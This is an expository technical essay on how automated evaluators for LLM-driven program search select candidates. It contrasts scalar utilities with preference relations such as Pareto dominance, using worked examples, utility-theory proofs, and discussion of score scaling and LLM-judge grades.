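# Scalar utilities and preference relations as selection rules for automated evaluators

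## What an evaluator returns and what a selection rule does with it

An automated evaluator is software that tries out a proposed solution to a problem, called a candidate, and measures the result. A candidate may be a computer program, a prompt for a language model, or an answer to a question. The evaluator usually returns a few numbers and a list of passed and failed tests, often with a written judgement from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. Choosing between candidates requires a selection rule, which is a procedure for deciding from these results which candidate to keep.

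Selection rules come in two kinds. A scalar utility is a function that gives each candidate's results a single number, where higher is better. A preference relation compares two sets of results and ranks one above the other without giving either a number, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The distinction comes from economics. Economists once treated preference as a by-product of utility. They held that a person preferred X to Y because X gave more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure such pleasure and that social scientists should therefore confine themselves to comparisons. Designers of automated evaluators face a similar choice, but they do have measurements, usually more than they can easily combine.

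### How a search uses its evaluator

The choice matters most in automated search, where an LLM writes candidates and software keeps the better ones. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes a loop that such systems share. A database holds the programs found so far and their scores. The system picks one or more programs as parents, usually favouring those with high scores. An LLM then rewrites a parent, or combines several, into a new program. A user-supplied evaluation function runs the new program and gives it one or more scores, such as accuracy and latency (response time). The loop repeats until it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs.

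*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's version of this loop, in which the user writes a function called `evaluate` that returns a set of named numbers, all to be maximised. One number is enough for some tasks, such as finding the largest possible graph with a certain property, where the function checks that the property holds and returns the graph's size. Other tasks yield several numbers. An illustrative prompt for improving an image classifier lists an accuracy, a second score based on prediction error, and the plain average of the two. These are 0.796, 0.230 and 0.513 for an earlier program, and 0.862, 0.387 and 0.624 for the current one. The current program is ahead on both measures, so it ranks higher even without the average. The average would matter if one program had the better accuracy and the other the better error score, because the ranking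 would then depend on how the average trades one measure against the other.

A search also makes this decision at several points. It selects which programs stay in the database, which become parents, and which one the user receives at the end. These selections can follow different rules, although they often share one.

### The record and the rule in KAPSO

A general statement of what an evaluator must supply comes from Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani (2026), in *KAPSO*. Their framework takes a goal in plain language, a budget and an evaluator, and a coding agent then improves a program through repeated experiments. An "evaluator contract" fixes how to run a candidate, what to measure, how to compare the results, how to combine repeated runs of the same candidate, and when to stop. One run of a candidate c produces a measurement record with four parts:

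R(c) = (status, metrics, feedback, artifacts)

The status is either success or error. The metrics are one or more quantitative measurements. The feedback is qualitative and consists of free text or structured diagnostics. It can include an LLM judge's rationale, which is the written explanation a language model produces when it grades or compares candidates. The artifacts are anything else the run produces, such as logs, traces and output files.

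The contract requires a selection rule over these records, which can take one of two forms. The first is a scalar utility U, which maps each record to a real number; the search looks for the candidate with the highest U, or the highest expected U if results vary between runs. The second is a preference relation ≻, where R(x) ≻ R(y) means that x has the better record. Nadafian and colleagues intend this form for evaluators that do not naturally produce a single number, and they allow it to use several metrics and the written feedback.

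The contract allows an automated metric, a test suite, a rule-based comparator, an LLM judge, or a person to carry out the rule. An LLM judge can supply a utility by grading each candidate from 1 to 10, or verdicts for a preference relation by reporting only which of two candidates is better.

Under both forms, a candidate whose status is "error" must rank below every candidate that works. A utility assigns the failed candidate a special value such as minus infinity, and a preference relation always prefers a working record to a failed one. The coding agent has a limited number of attempts to repair a crash or a badly formatted output before the candidate is treated as failed.

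The KAPSO loop ends by returning the best candidate under the selection rule. A utility over a finite list of candidates always gives at least one of them the highest number. But the contract sets no further conditions on the preference relation ≻, so there may be no best candidate, or several that ≻ does not rank above one another.

The experiments do not show how much the choice between a scalar utility and a preference relation matters, because KAPSO selects by a number in both. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, a grader scores each submission, and the run stops early if the score earns a medal. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, KAPSO runs each accepted program several times, averages its public score, and sends the program with the highest average to the private evaluation. KAPSO did well on both benchmarks, and it won medals in 50.67% of the MLE-Bench competitions,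 against 35.11% for the best open-source agent in the comparison. These results support the framework with a numeric rule, but the paper does not test the preference relation it defines.

### Much measured, one number used

KAPSO's experiments are typical. Several other systems from 2025 and 2026 also record a good deal about each candidate and then select on a single number.

In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms*, Lou, Luo and Meng (2026) evolved a method for dividing a map into regions. Their evaluator returns five metrics, including running time and the Rand Index, which measures how closely the regions found match the true ones. Selection uses a sixth field, `combined_score`, which despite its name is a copy of the Rand Index. The other four metrics go into the log. The researchers chose this design to keep the signal that guides the search separate from the measures they later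 used to judge the result.

*RankEvolve* (2026) combines two of its evaluator's three measurements into one score. The candidates are algorithms for finding relevant documents. For each data set, the evaluator stores recall (the share of relevant documents that appear in the first hundred results), nDCG (a measure of how well the first ten results are ordered), and latency. The selection score is 0.8 × average recall + 0.2 × average nDCG. The score leaves out latency, so two algorithms with the same average recall and nDCG get the same score even if one takes ten times as long.

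The parts of a record that the selection rule ignores may still influence the search through the LLM's prompt. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), each program receives a scalar fitness, "public metrics" and textual feedback, and the LLM sees the metrics when it writes the next version. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a similar payload, with an overall score for the search to maximise, the individual sub-scores and penalties, and textual insights for future prompts. This payload is close to KAPSO's record, except that the evaluator applies the utility itself and includes the resulting score in what it returns.

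Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends starting with a single objective because it is simpler to reason about and debug, although AlphaEvolve can also track several metrics. The drawback of a single objective is that somebody has to decide how the metrics trade off, usually before seeing any candidates.

### Five candidates

To compare selection rules, suppose a search has produced five versions of a program that classifies documents. The evaluator runs 50 tests, measures accuracy and latency, and asks an LLM judge to grade the code's readability, with higher grades for clearer code.

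| Candidate | Status | Tests passed | Accuracy | Latency | Readability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 50/50 | 81% | 120 ms | 3 |
| B | success | 50/50 | 84% | 200 ms | 2 |
| C | success | 48/50 | 88% | 90 ms | 4 |
| D | success | 50/50 | 80% | 130 ms | 3 |
| E | error | none | none | none | none |

Candidate C's record also contains a rationale. The judge writes that the code is short and well organised, and that both failed tests use an empty input file, for which the program returns a blank result instead of the error message the specification requires.

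Candidate E crashed and has no metrics, so under KAPSO's convention it ranks below the other four. Those four can be compared using vocabulary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds from one basic relation, "at least as good as". If X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X, then X is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they tie. If neither is at least as good as the other, the pair is undecided. A relation is complete if every pair is either ranked or tied, and incomplete if any pair is undecided.

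Neither a tie nor an undecided pair produces a winner, so they are easy to confuse, but only a tie is a finding that two records are equally good. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, define an automated comparator as a function that takes an input and two outputs and returns a win, a draw or a loss. Such a comparator is complete by construction because it always returns one of these three results. When they rank whole text-generation systems, however, they require a statistically significant difference in win rates. Some pairs may still be undecided when the budget for human ratings runs out, in which case the ranking is only partial.

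A relation is transitive if, whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. Direct comparison does not guarantee transitivity. Suppose an LLM judge prefers A to B for its latency, B to C for its test results, and C to A for its accuracy. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle, so no candidate is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in human choices, where different properties of the options decide different comparisons. A scalar utility cannot produce a cycle, because "higher than" is transitive for numbers.

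Pareto dominance is a preference relation that needs only the measurements and the direction in which each improves, with no additional information about anyone's preferences (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018, *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*). A record dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the non-dominated set. Dominance is always transitive but seldom complete. Among A to D, it decides only one of the six pairs. A beats D because it has higher accuracy and lower latency, with equal tests and readability. The other five pairs each involve a trade-off and stay undecided.

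Some searches use dominance directly. *GEPA* (2025), a method for improving prompts, treats each training example as a separate criterion. It keeps every prompt that achieves the best score on at least one example, removes those that another prompt dominates, and draws the next parent from the rest. *optimize_anything* (2026) extends Pareto-based search to metrics as well as examples. Both keep a group of candidates and can continue searching without ranking all of them.

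### Four rules applied to the same records

Now suppose the user wants one program. A first rule gives the four criteria equal weight. Because their units differ, the rule rescales each criterion so that the worst of the four candidates gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages each candidate's four scores.

| Candidate | Tests | Accuracy | Latency | Readability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
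| A | 1 | 0.125 | 0.727 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.636 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

Candidate C wins clearly. It scores 0 on tests but is the best of the four on everything else. This kind of rule is compensatory, meaning a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another.

A second rule ranks candidates by tests passed and uses accuracy only to break ties. A, B and D all pass 50 tests, and B has the highest accuracy among them, so B wins, although it came last under equal weights. B's slow response and poor readability grade don't affect the result because accuracy has already broken the tie.

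The third rule uses a gate, a condition that a candidate must meet before its other qualities count. Here the condition is passing all 50 tests. The rule eliminates C and selects A, which has the highest equal-weight mean of the remaining three, 0.59.

Pareto dominance, as a fourth rule, removes D and returns A, B and C.

Three rules give three different winners, and the fourth does not choose between them. None of the rules makes an arithmetic error or obviously ignores the evidence, and each would suit some users. The gate is natural where a single failed test blocks a release. Ranking by tests and then by accuracy would suit a team that runs the program overnight and doesn't care about 80 milliseconds. Equal weights might do for a prototype. D never wins under any of the rules, because any utility that rises with every criterion must place A above D.

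None of these rules uses C's rationale. After reading it, one developer might take C because the two failures seem to have a single, easily fixed cause, while another might rule C out because their system depends on that error message. The count of 48 out of 50 is compatible with either decision. The written feedback can affect the choice only if someone turns it into a metric or gives the decision to a judge, human or LLM, who reads it.

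The rules also differ in when the user has to decide which trade-offs to accept. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish approaches in which the decision maker states preferences before the search, for instance as weights in a utility function, from those in which the search finds the non-dominated candidates and the decision maker then chooses among them. With equal weights, the user accepted the trade between C's two failed tests and its other advantages before C existed. If the rule is dominance, the user sees A, B and C together and still has to pick one.

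## When a preference can be written as a number

Two of the four rules applied to candidates A to E compare records without computing a score. One ranks by tests passed and then by accuracy, and the other is Pareto dominance. A scalar utility can reproduce the tests-first rule exactly but cannot reproduce dominance. Both results follow from theorems in economics that apply to evaluators with little change.

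The notation x ≽ y means that record x is at least as good as record y. A utility u represents this relation if, for every pair of records, x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Any relation that has such a u must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers has both properties. Whether every complete and transitive relation has a utility depends on how many different records are possible.

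### Finite and countable pools

A preference relation on a finite pool of candidates can be written as a number. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove this by removing the worst candidates and giving them the number 1, then removing the worst of those that remain and giving them 2, and so on. A shorter proof lets u(x) be the number of candidates in the pool, including x itself, that x is at least as good as.

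For a finite set of options, let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≽ y is false, then by completeness y is strictly better than x. So u(y) counts every option that u(x) counts, plus y itself, which gives u(y) > u(x). Therefore u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

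Under the tests-first rule, the counts are 1 for E, 2 for C, 3 for D, 4 for A and 5 for B. Under dominance, the same count gives 3 for A (itself, D and E), 2 each for B, C and D, and 1 for E. These numbers rank A above B and tie B with C, although dominance does not rank either pair. The proof fails at its second step because, without completeness, y need not be better than x when x ≽ y is false.

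A search keeps adding candidates, and each new one can change the counts. In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean avoids this by taking the candidates one at a time and giving each a number that fits its rank among those already numbered. Such a number always exists because there is another number between any two. Earlier numbers never change, so the method works even for an endless list. Every complete and transitive relation on a countable set therefore has a utility.

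### Lexicographic rules

The tests-first rule is a lexicographic order, named for the way a dictionary sorts words, letter by letter. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate one with a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns. A viewer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The formula 50 × row − column + 1 represents this preference, because moving back one row adds 50 and no move within a row can add more than 49.

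The same method works for the tests-first rule. The utility 101 × tests passed + accuracy in per cent gives B 5,134, A 5,131, D 5,130 and C 4,936. It is a weighted sum, but the weight on tests is so large that no gain in accuracy can make up for a failed test.

When the priorities are reversed, accuracy comes first and tests break ties. If the evaluator reports accuracy in whole percentage points, 51 × accuracy + tests gives this ranking. If it reports hundredths of a point, the weight on accuracy has to rise to 5,100. Each further digit multiplies the weight by ten, and with unlimited precision no weight is large enough.

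Osborne and Rubinstein credit Gérard Debreu (1954) with the result that no utility function, however complicated, can represent the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose some function u did. For each first coordinate a, the pair (a, 1) outranks (a, 0), so there is a gap between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1). The gaps for different values of a cannot overlap, because every pair with the larger first coordinate outranks every pair with the smaller one. Each gap contains a rational number, so every real number a between 0 and 1 would have a rational number of its own. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers.

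The general condition for a utility to exist is that the relation has a countable order-dense subset, meaning a countable set of records such that whenever x beats y, some member ranks no higher than x and no lower than y. Mandler (2020) calls this condition classical in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*. For lexicographic orders, Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) found a simpler condition in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*. Leaving ties aside, a utility exists only if every criterion except the least important has countably many levels. The tests-first rule meets this condition even if accuracy is infinitely precise.

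An evaluator stores a limited number of digits, so a utility can in principle always represent its lexicographic rules. Programming the comparison directly may still be safer, because a standard floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, and a formula that packs several criteria into one number can need more than that.

### The small-improvement test

Undecided pairs cannot be recorded as ties, even though doing so would make dominance complete. Suppose A⁺ is the same program as candidate A with its latency cut from 120 ms to 119 ms, so that A⁺ dominates A. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since A passes two more tests and C is ahead on everything else. If A and C were tied, A⁺ would have to dominate C, because it dominates something equally good. But C still has better accuracy, latency and readability than A⁺, so A⁺ does not dominate C, and A and C cannot be tied.

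Philosophers call this the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it for preferences to the 1950s. In Joseph Raz's example, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

Some philosophers reply that the careers are comparable and we lack the knowledge to compare them. Others hold that "better" is vague, so that one career is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Ruth Chang, who named the argument, accepts that the options are not equal but argues that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par".

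These objections matter when a person or an LLM is the judge, but not for dominance, where the definition settles every premise. A judge who calls A and C equal, and then calls A⁺ and C equal, may be undecided or may not have noticed the one-millisecond difference between A and A⁺. The test works only if the improvement is large enough for the judge to notice and care about.

LLMs also differ in whether they identify undecided pairs. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on partial orders, in which some pairs have no ranking. When the models answered freely, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B reliably identified such pairs as incomparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often as the number of stated preferences grew, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did, falling to 0% at 150 stated preferences. These models are no longer current, but the differences between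 them are a reason to test a judge on pairs known to be undecided before relying on its ties.

### Representing an incomplete relation with several utilities

An incomplete relation needs more than one utility. Dominance uses four, one for each criterion, with latency counted negatively. A multi-utility representation generalises this to any family of utilities, in which x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the family. If two utilities rank a pair in opposite ways, the pair is undecided. For example, a user who can say only that tests deserve between 40% and 60% of the weight has described a family of utilities.

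Every transitive relation in which each record is at least as good as itself has a multi-utility representation. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, attribute this result to Evren and Ok. The proof defines, for each record z, a utility that gives x the value 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x scores at least as high as y on all of these utilities. If x ≽ y is false, x scores lower than y on the utility for z = y, which gives y a 1 and x a 0. On a finite pool, the sum of these utilities is the count from the earlier proof.

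Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that a family of continuous utilities can represent a preference relation under weak conditions, but that stronger conditions are needed if the family must be finite. For a finite pool of candidates, a finite family always exists, since one utility per candidate is enough. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, had earlier represented relations that are "not too incomplete" with a utility whose value is a list of numbers.

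This line of work began with Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) reports that Aumann found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". His approach uses a single utility that respects every strict preference and every tie, but may rank undecided pairs either way, as *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) explains. The count under dominance is a utility of this kind. It is highest for A, which nothing dominates, but the numbers alone are not enough to tell that A and B are undecided. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) preserved that information by using a family of utilities instead.

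Maximising one member of the family alone can return a dominated candidate. A, B and D all pass 50 tests, so a search that maximises only tests passed might return D, even though A dominates it. Alcantud and colleagues' construction avoids this by adding to each member a positive multiple of a utility that is always higher for the strictly preferred candidate. For example, adding a thousandth of the count to tests passed gives A 50.003 and D 50.002.

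### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Many utility functions can represent the same preference, since doubling or cubing every number leaves the order unchanged. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, prove that two functions give the same comparisons exactly when a strictly increasing transformation turns one into the other. A scale is ordinal if only the order of its numbers is meaningful. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful, and a rule that averages needs such a scale.

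The tests-first rule shows what can go wrong. Both 101 × tests + accuracy and 10,000 × tests + accuracy represent it, so they rank every pair of single records the same way. Suppose program P passes all 50 tests with 80% accuracy in every run. Program Q has 90% accuracy but fails one test in one run out of 20.

| Utility | Average for P | Average for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 × tests + accuracy | 5,130 | 5,134.95 | Q |
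| 10,000 × tests + accuracy | 500,080 | 499,590 | P |

The right average depends on how much accuracy would justify a small risk of a failed test. Neither the comparisons between single records nor the tests-first rule determines that amount.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility covers preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield different results with known probabilities, such as a program whose results vary between runs. The preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that if x beats y and y beats z, a gamble between x and z still beats y when the chance of z is small enough. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. If preferences meet these conditions, each result can be given a utility so that the lotteries are ranked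 by their average utility. Only the zero point and unit of that utility are arbitrary.

Continuity and independence can both fail. A user who would not accept even a tiny chance of a failed test in return for better accuracy violates continuity, and no finite weight on tests can represent that user's preferences. Independence is plausible for gambles, but McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people's preferences satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. They also show that, without completeness, independence and a form of continuity are enough to represent a preference by a family of expected utilities if the lotteries range over a countable set of outcomes.

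A cardinal scale is also needed without randomness, whenever a candidate handles many tasks. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the preferred language model from data that record only which response is better on each prompt. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another on a question of style. Two users may agree about both comparisons but disagree about which question matters more. They supply identical data but want different models, so any algorithm must fail one of them.

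Whitfill and Slocum addressed this by asking people how much they would pay for the better response. In an experiment with models that differed on only three prompts, people also stated which model they preferred overall. Training on the prices favoured that model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on wins alone. In a larger experiment, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but weighting responses by the stated prices widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. This is good evidence that the prices contain information missing from the wins. However, nobody paid the prices they stated, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

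A common alternative infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that almost everyone will prefer the response without the flaw, whether the flaw is a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. The frequencies are therefore nearly the same, although the dangerous advice matters far more.

### Optimising from comparisons alone

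A search can avoid the problem of scale if it never uses the size of a score. Scheinberg and Xiong call this function-free optimization. They start with a preference relation on points in d-dimensional space and assume no objective function. The search gets information only from a comparison oracle, which takes two points and returns either the better one or a tie.

Their method replaces the gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest, with a direction that can be found from comparisons. The points tied with the current point normally form a surface. The method compares the current point with nearby points to find d − 1 directions that run almost along this surface. The line perpendicular to all of these directions leads to better points on one side and worse points on the other. The search steps to the better side and repeats.

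Finding this direction to accuracy ε takes on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons, close to the proven minimum of order d log(1/ε). If the full search starts at distance D from the best points, it takes on the order of D²/ε² steps and dD²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach a point that is tied with some point within ε of a best point. Halving ε roughly quadruples both numbers. The number of steps matches the minimum for methods that move along directions of this kind.

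The guarantees require a complete and transitive relation. Its sets of "at least this good" points must be convex, with smooth boundaries that meet a further condition on their curvature near the optimum. The guarantees also require an oracle that never makes a mistake. If an oracle is right with probability at least ½ + ν on every comparison, repeating comparisons can make it reliable, and the number of repetitions needed is proportional to 1/ν². An oracle that is right 60% of the time needs about six times as many repetitions as one that is right 75% of the time. Scheinberg and Xiong exclude oracles whose accuracy depends on how far apart two points are in value, because this brings back an objective function.

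These counts apply to tuning numerical settings. They do not cover a search in which an LLM rewrites programs, since programs are not points in a space with distances and directions. However, any algorithm that uses only comparisons, including a program search, behaves identically under every utility that ranks the candidates in the same order. The scale of the scores therefore has no effect on such a search, but it does matter in one that picks parents with probabilities proportional to their scores.

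### What separates the two kinds of rule in a finite pool

In a finite pool of candidates, a utility can always replace a preference relation that is complete, transitive and unaffected by which other candidates are present. No utility can replace a relation that leaves pairs undecided or contains cycles. Debreu's counterexample does not apply to finite pools because it requires a continuum.

The same conflicting criteria can produce incompleteness or a cycle, depending on the rule that combines them. Suppose one criterion ranks three candidates X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A rule that requires all three criteria to agree leaves every pair undecided. Majority rule decides every pair, but X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Osborne and Rubinstein use this example, known as the Condorcet paradox, to show that majority rule need not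 be transitive.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if there are no ties, such cycles are the only obstacle to representing a group's preferences with a reward model, which is a scalar utility learned from human judgements. With three or more people ranking responses, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This second result assumes that people's rankings follow a particular random model, so it does not give the rate of cycles in any real group.

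Individuals also produce cycles. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, and only 15% of about 1,300 responses were fully transitive. Some inconsistencies arose because two of the descriptions listed the same features in a different order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found inconsistencies in LLMs that random noise around a single ordering could not explain. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several orderings often fitted better. For such a model, a single utility may average over orderings that are each consistent.

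A rule can also depend on which other candidates are present. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, a choice rule can be represented by a utility function exactly when it meets two conditions, α and β. Under α, a rule that picks a candidate from a pool must also pick it from any subset of that pool that contains it. Under β, if a rule picks two candidates from one pool, it must pick both or neither from any larger pool that includes the first pool.

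The equal-weight rule applied earlier to A to D violates α, because it rescales each criterion between the worst and best values in the pool. Suppose the pool also includes a candidate F, with 48 tests passed, 20% accuracy, 2,000 ms latency and a readability grade of 1. All four of the others dominate F, but its poor values widen the ranges for accuracy, latency and readability. This shrinks C's advantages on those criteria, while C still scores 0 on tests passed because of its two failures. A's mean rises from 0.59 to 0.89, C's stays at 0.75, and A replaces C as the winner. Fixing the scales before the search would prevent this.

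People can show a similar effect when they are undecided. Evren describes a model by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella in which a third option makes a person more likely to choose whichever of two incomparable options dominates it. Candidate A dominates D but B and C do not, so showing D to a human judge might make the judge more likely to choose A.

The remaining difference is that a utility with a cardinal scale can rank candidates by their average results. An evaluator may have a cardinal scale for some criteria, such as accuracy, and only an order for others, such as a readability grade. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) offers a rule for this case that ranks one classifier at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility that fits the available information. With more cardinal information, fewer utilities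 fit, so the rule can decide more pairs.

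## Building one number from a mixed record

The counting proof in the previous section assigns each candidate a number only after someone has ranked the pool. A working evaluator has to compute the number from the record itself. It must convert the metrics so that higher is always better, put them on a common scale, turn written feedback into a grade, combine the results, and decide what score to give a failed run. A choice at any of these steps can change which candidate wins.

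### Direction and scale

Accuracy should be high and latency low, so latency enters the score with a minus sign. A metric with a target, such as the length of a summary that should run to 200 words, can enter as minus its distance from the target.

Scaling usually maps the worst value of a criterion to 0 and the best to 1:

z = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

The equal-weight rule took "worst" and "best" from the pool, and in the previous section one poor candidate changed its winner from C to A. A gate on the tests would have removed that candidate, which failed two of them, but it would not protect against a poor candidate that passes. Suppose the rule first removes everything that fails a test, then rescales accuracy, latency and readability over the remaining candidates and averages them. A beats B by 0.75 to 0.33. Now let F be a program that passes all 50 tests with 80% accuracy, 2,500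 ms latency and a readability grade of 1. A, B and D all dominate it.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Latency | Readability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without F | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B, without F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A, with F | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B, with F | 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Adding F widened the latency scale, so the 80 ms by which B is slower than A is now about 3% of the scale instead of all of it.

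Designers still have a reason to scale scores within a group of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a text-similarity score that can exceed 0.9 whether an answer has one mistake or ten. Rescaling within the group spreads such scores out. The paper also notes that rescaling alone could raise scores to full credit in a group where every answer fails an essential criterion.

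One remedy is to set each criterion's scale using only the non-dominated candidates. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) calls the best value on each criterion the ideal point and the worst value among non-dominated solutions the nadir point. F is dominated, so it cannot move either point, and A beats B by 0.67 to 0.33 with or without it. A new non-dominated candidate can still change the result. If F had 85% accuracy, it would be non-dominated, and B would beat A by 0.74 to 0.67.

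Fixing the scales before the search removes the problem. Suppose accuracy runs from 70% to 90%, latency from 250 ms to 50 ms and readability from 1 to 5, with anything beyond an end counted as 0 or 1. A then scores 0.57 and B 0.40, whatever else is in the pool. But the user must choose the ends before knowing what is achievable, and a 300 ms program gets the same latency score as a 3,000 ms one. The ends also affect how much each measure counts. If accuracy ran from 80% to 90% and latency from 2,500 ms to 0, B would win by 0.523 to 0.517, even though the stated weights would still be equal. Ceyhan gives this dependence on scales and units as one reason people find numerical weights hard to interpret.

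### Turning text into a grade

An LLM judge can turn feedback into a number by grading it, say from 1 to 5. A finer method averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the judge gives grade 3 a probability of 60% and grade 4 a probability of 40%, the expected grade is 3.4. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) and *Judging the Judges* (2026) both compute grades this way. The method separates answers that would otherwise tie, but it assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

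The grade discards the reasons behind it. Candidate C's two failed tests had a single cause, but a program with two unrelated bugs could also get 4 out of 5. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that a single scalar "cannot explain its own rationale". The evaluator can recover some of this information by adding a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the program reports an error for an empty file, but somebody has to read a rationale like C's first to know that the criterion is worth adding.

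A total can also hide disagreement among graders. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) measured agreement between readers of Korean essays on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.821 for the total score, but 0.405 for creativity and 0.231 for natural Korean phrasing. A user who cares about phrasing would learn little from the reliable total.

Judge scores have their own scaling problem because a judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it minus the average for answers that do not. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times this gain. If the gain is 20 for factual accuracy and 5 for tone, equal stated weights make accuracy count four times as much as tone.

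Equalising the gains made the rankings worse in a test by Fan and colleagues. They scored groups of answers for which they knew which criteria each answer met, and counted how many groups came out entirely in the right order. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, raw scores ordered 75.30% of the groups correctly, and equalised scores 70.26%. Equalising also magnifies the judge's errors on any criterion with a small gain, because it divides by that gain. Reducing each score to yes or no cut the figure to 31.41%, largely because many answers then tied and the measure counts ties as errors. The best method tested kept the raw scores but clipped extreme ones, and reached 77.22%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, clipping raised the figure on the same data only from 84.89% to 85.37%. The clipping limits also depend on the current group of answers, so a new candidate can move them, as F moved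 the latency scale.

### Five ways to combine scores

In the formulas below, z₁ to zₙ are the scaled scores, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive and add up to 1.

| Rule | Utility | What can make up for a loss on one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ | A gain on any other, at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | z₁^w₁ × … × zₙ^wₙ | A proportional gain on another, unless a score is 0 |
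| Worst criterion | min(z₁, …, zₙ) | Nothing, if the loss is on the lowest score |
| Chebyshev | −max wᵢ(rᵢ − zᵢ) | Nothing, if that criterion has the largest weighted shortfall from the reference r |
| Penalty | weighted sum − λv | Gains worth λ for each unit of violation v |

If a weighted sum gives accuracy twice the weight of latency, a loss of 0.1 on accuracy always lowers the utility as much as a loss of 0.2 on latency. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes instead. With equal weights, halving one score cancels doubling another, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the utility by the same proportion as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A score of 0 on any criterion makes the utility 0.

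Economists call the weighted geometric mean a Cobb-Douglas utility and the worst-criterion rule a Leontief utility. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) use both to test methods that learn a utility from people's ratings. They grant that linear weights are easy to read and need less data to estimate, but they prove that when people's preferences depend on how criteria interact, a fitted rule that adds up separate criterion scores can make ranking errors of the same order as random guessing.

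The worst-criterion rule uses only the lowest score, so it can hide real differences. On the fixed scales above, A scores 0.55, 0.65 and 0.5 for accuracy, latency and readability, and D scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Both get a utility of 0.5, although A dominates D. Adding a thousandth of the mean score to each utility breaks the tie in A's favour.

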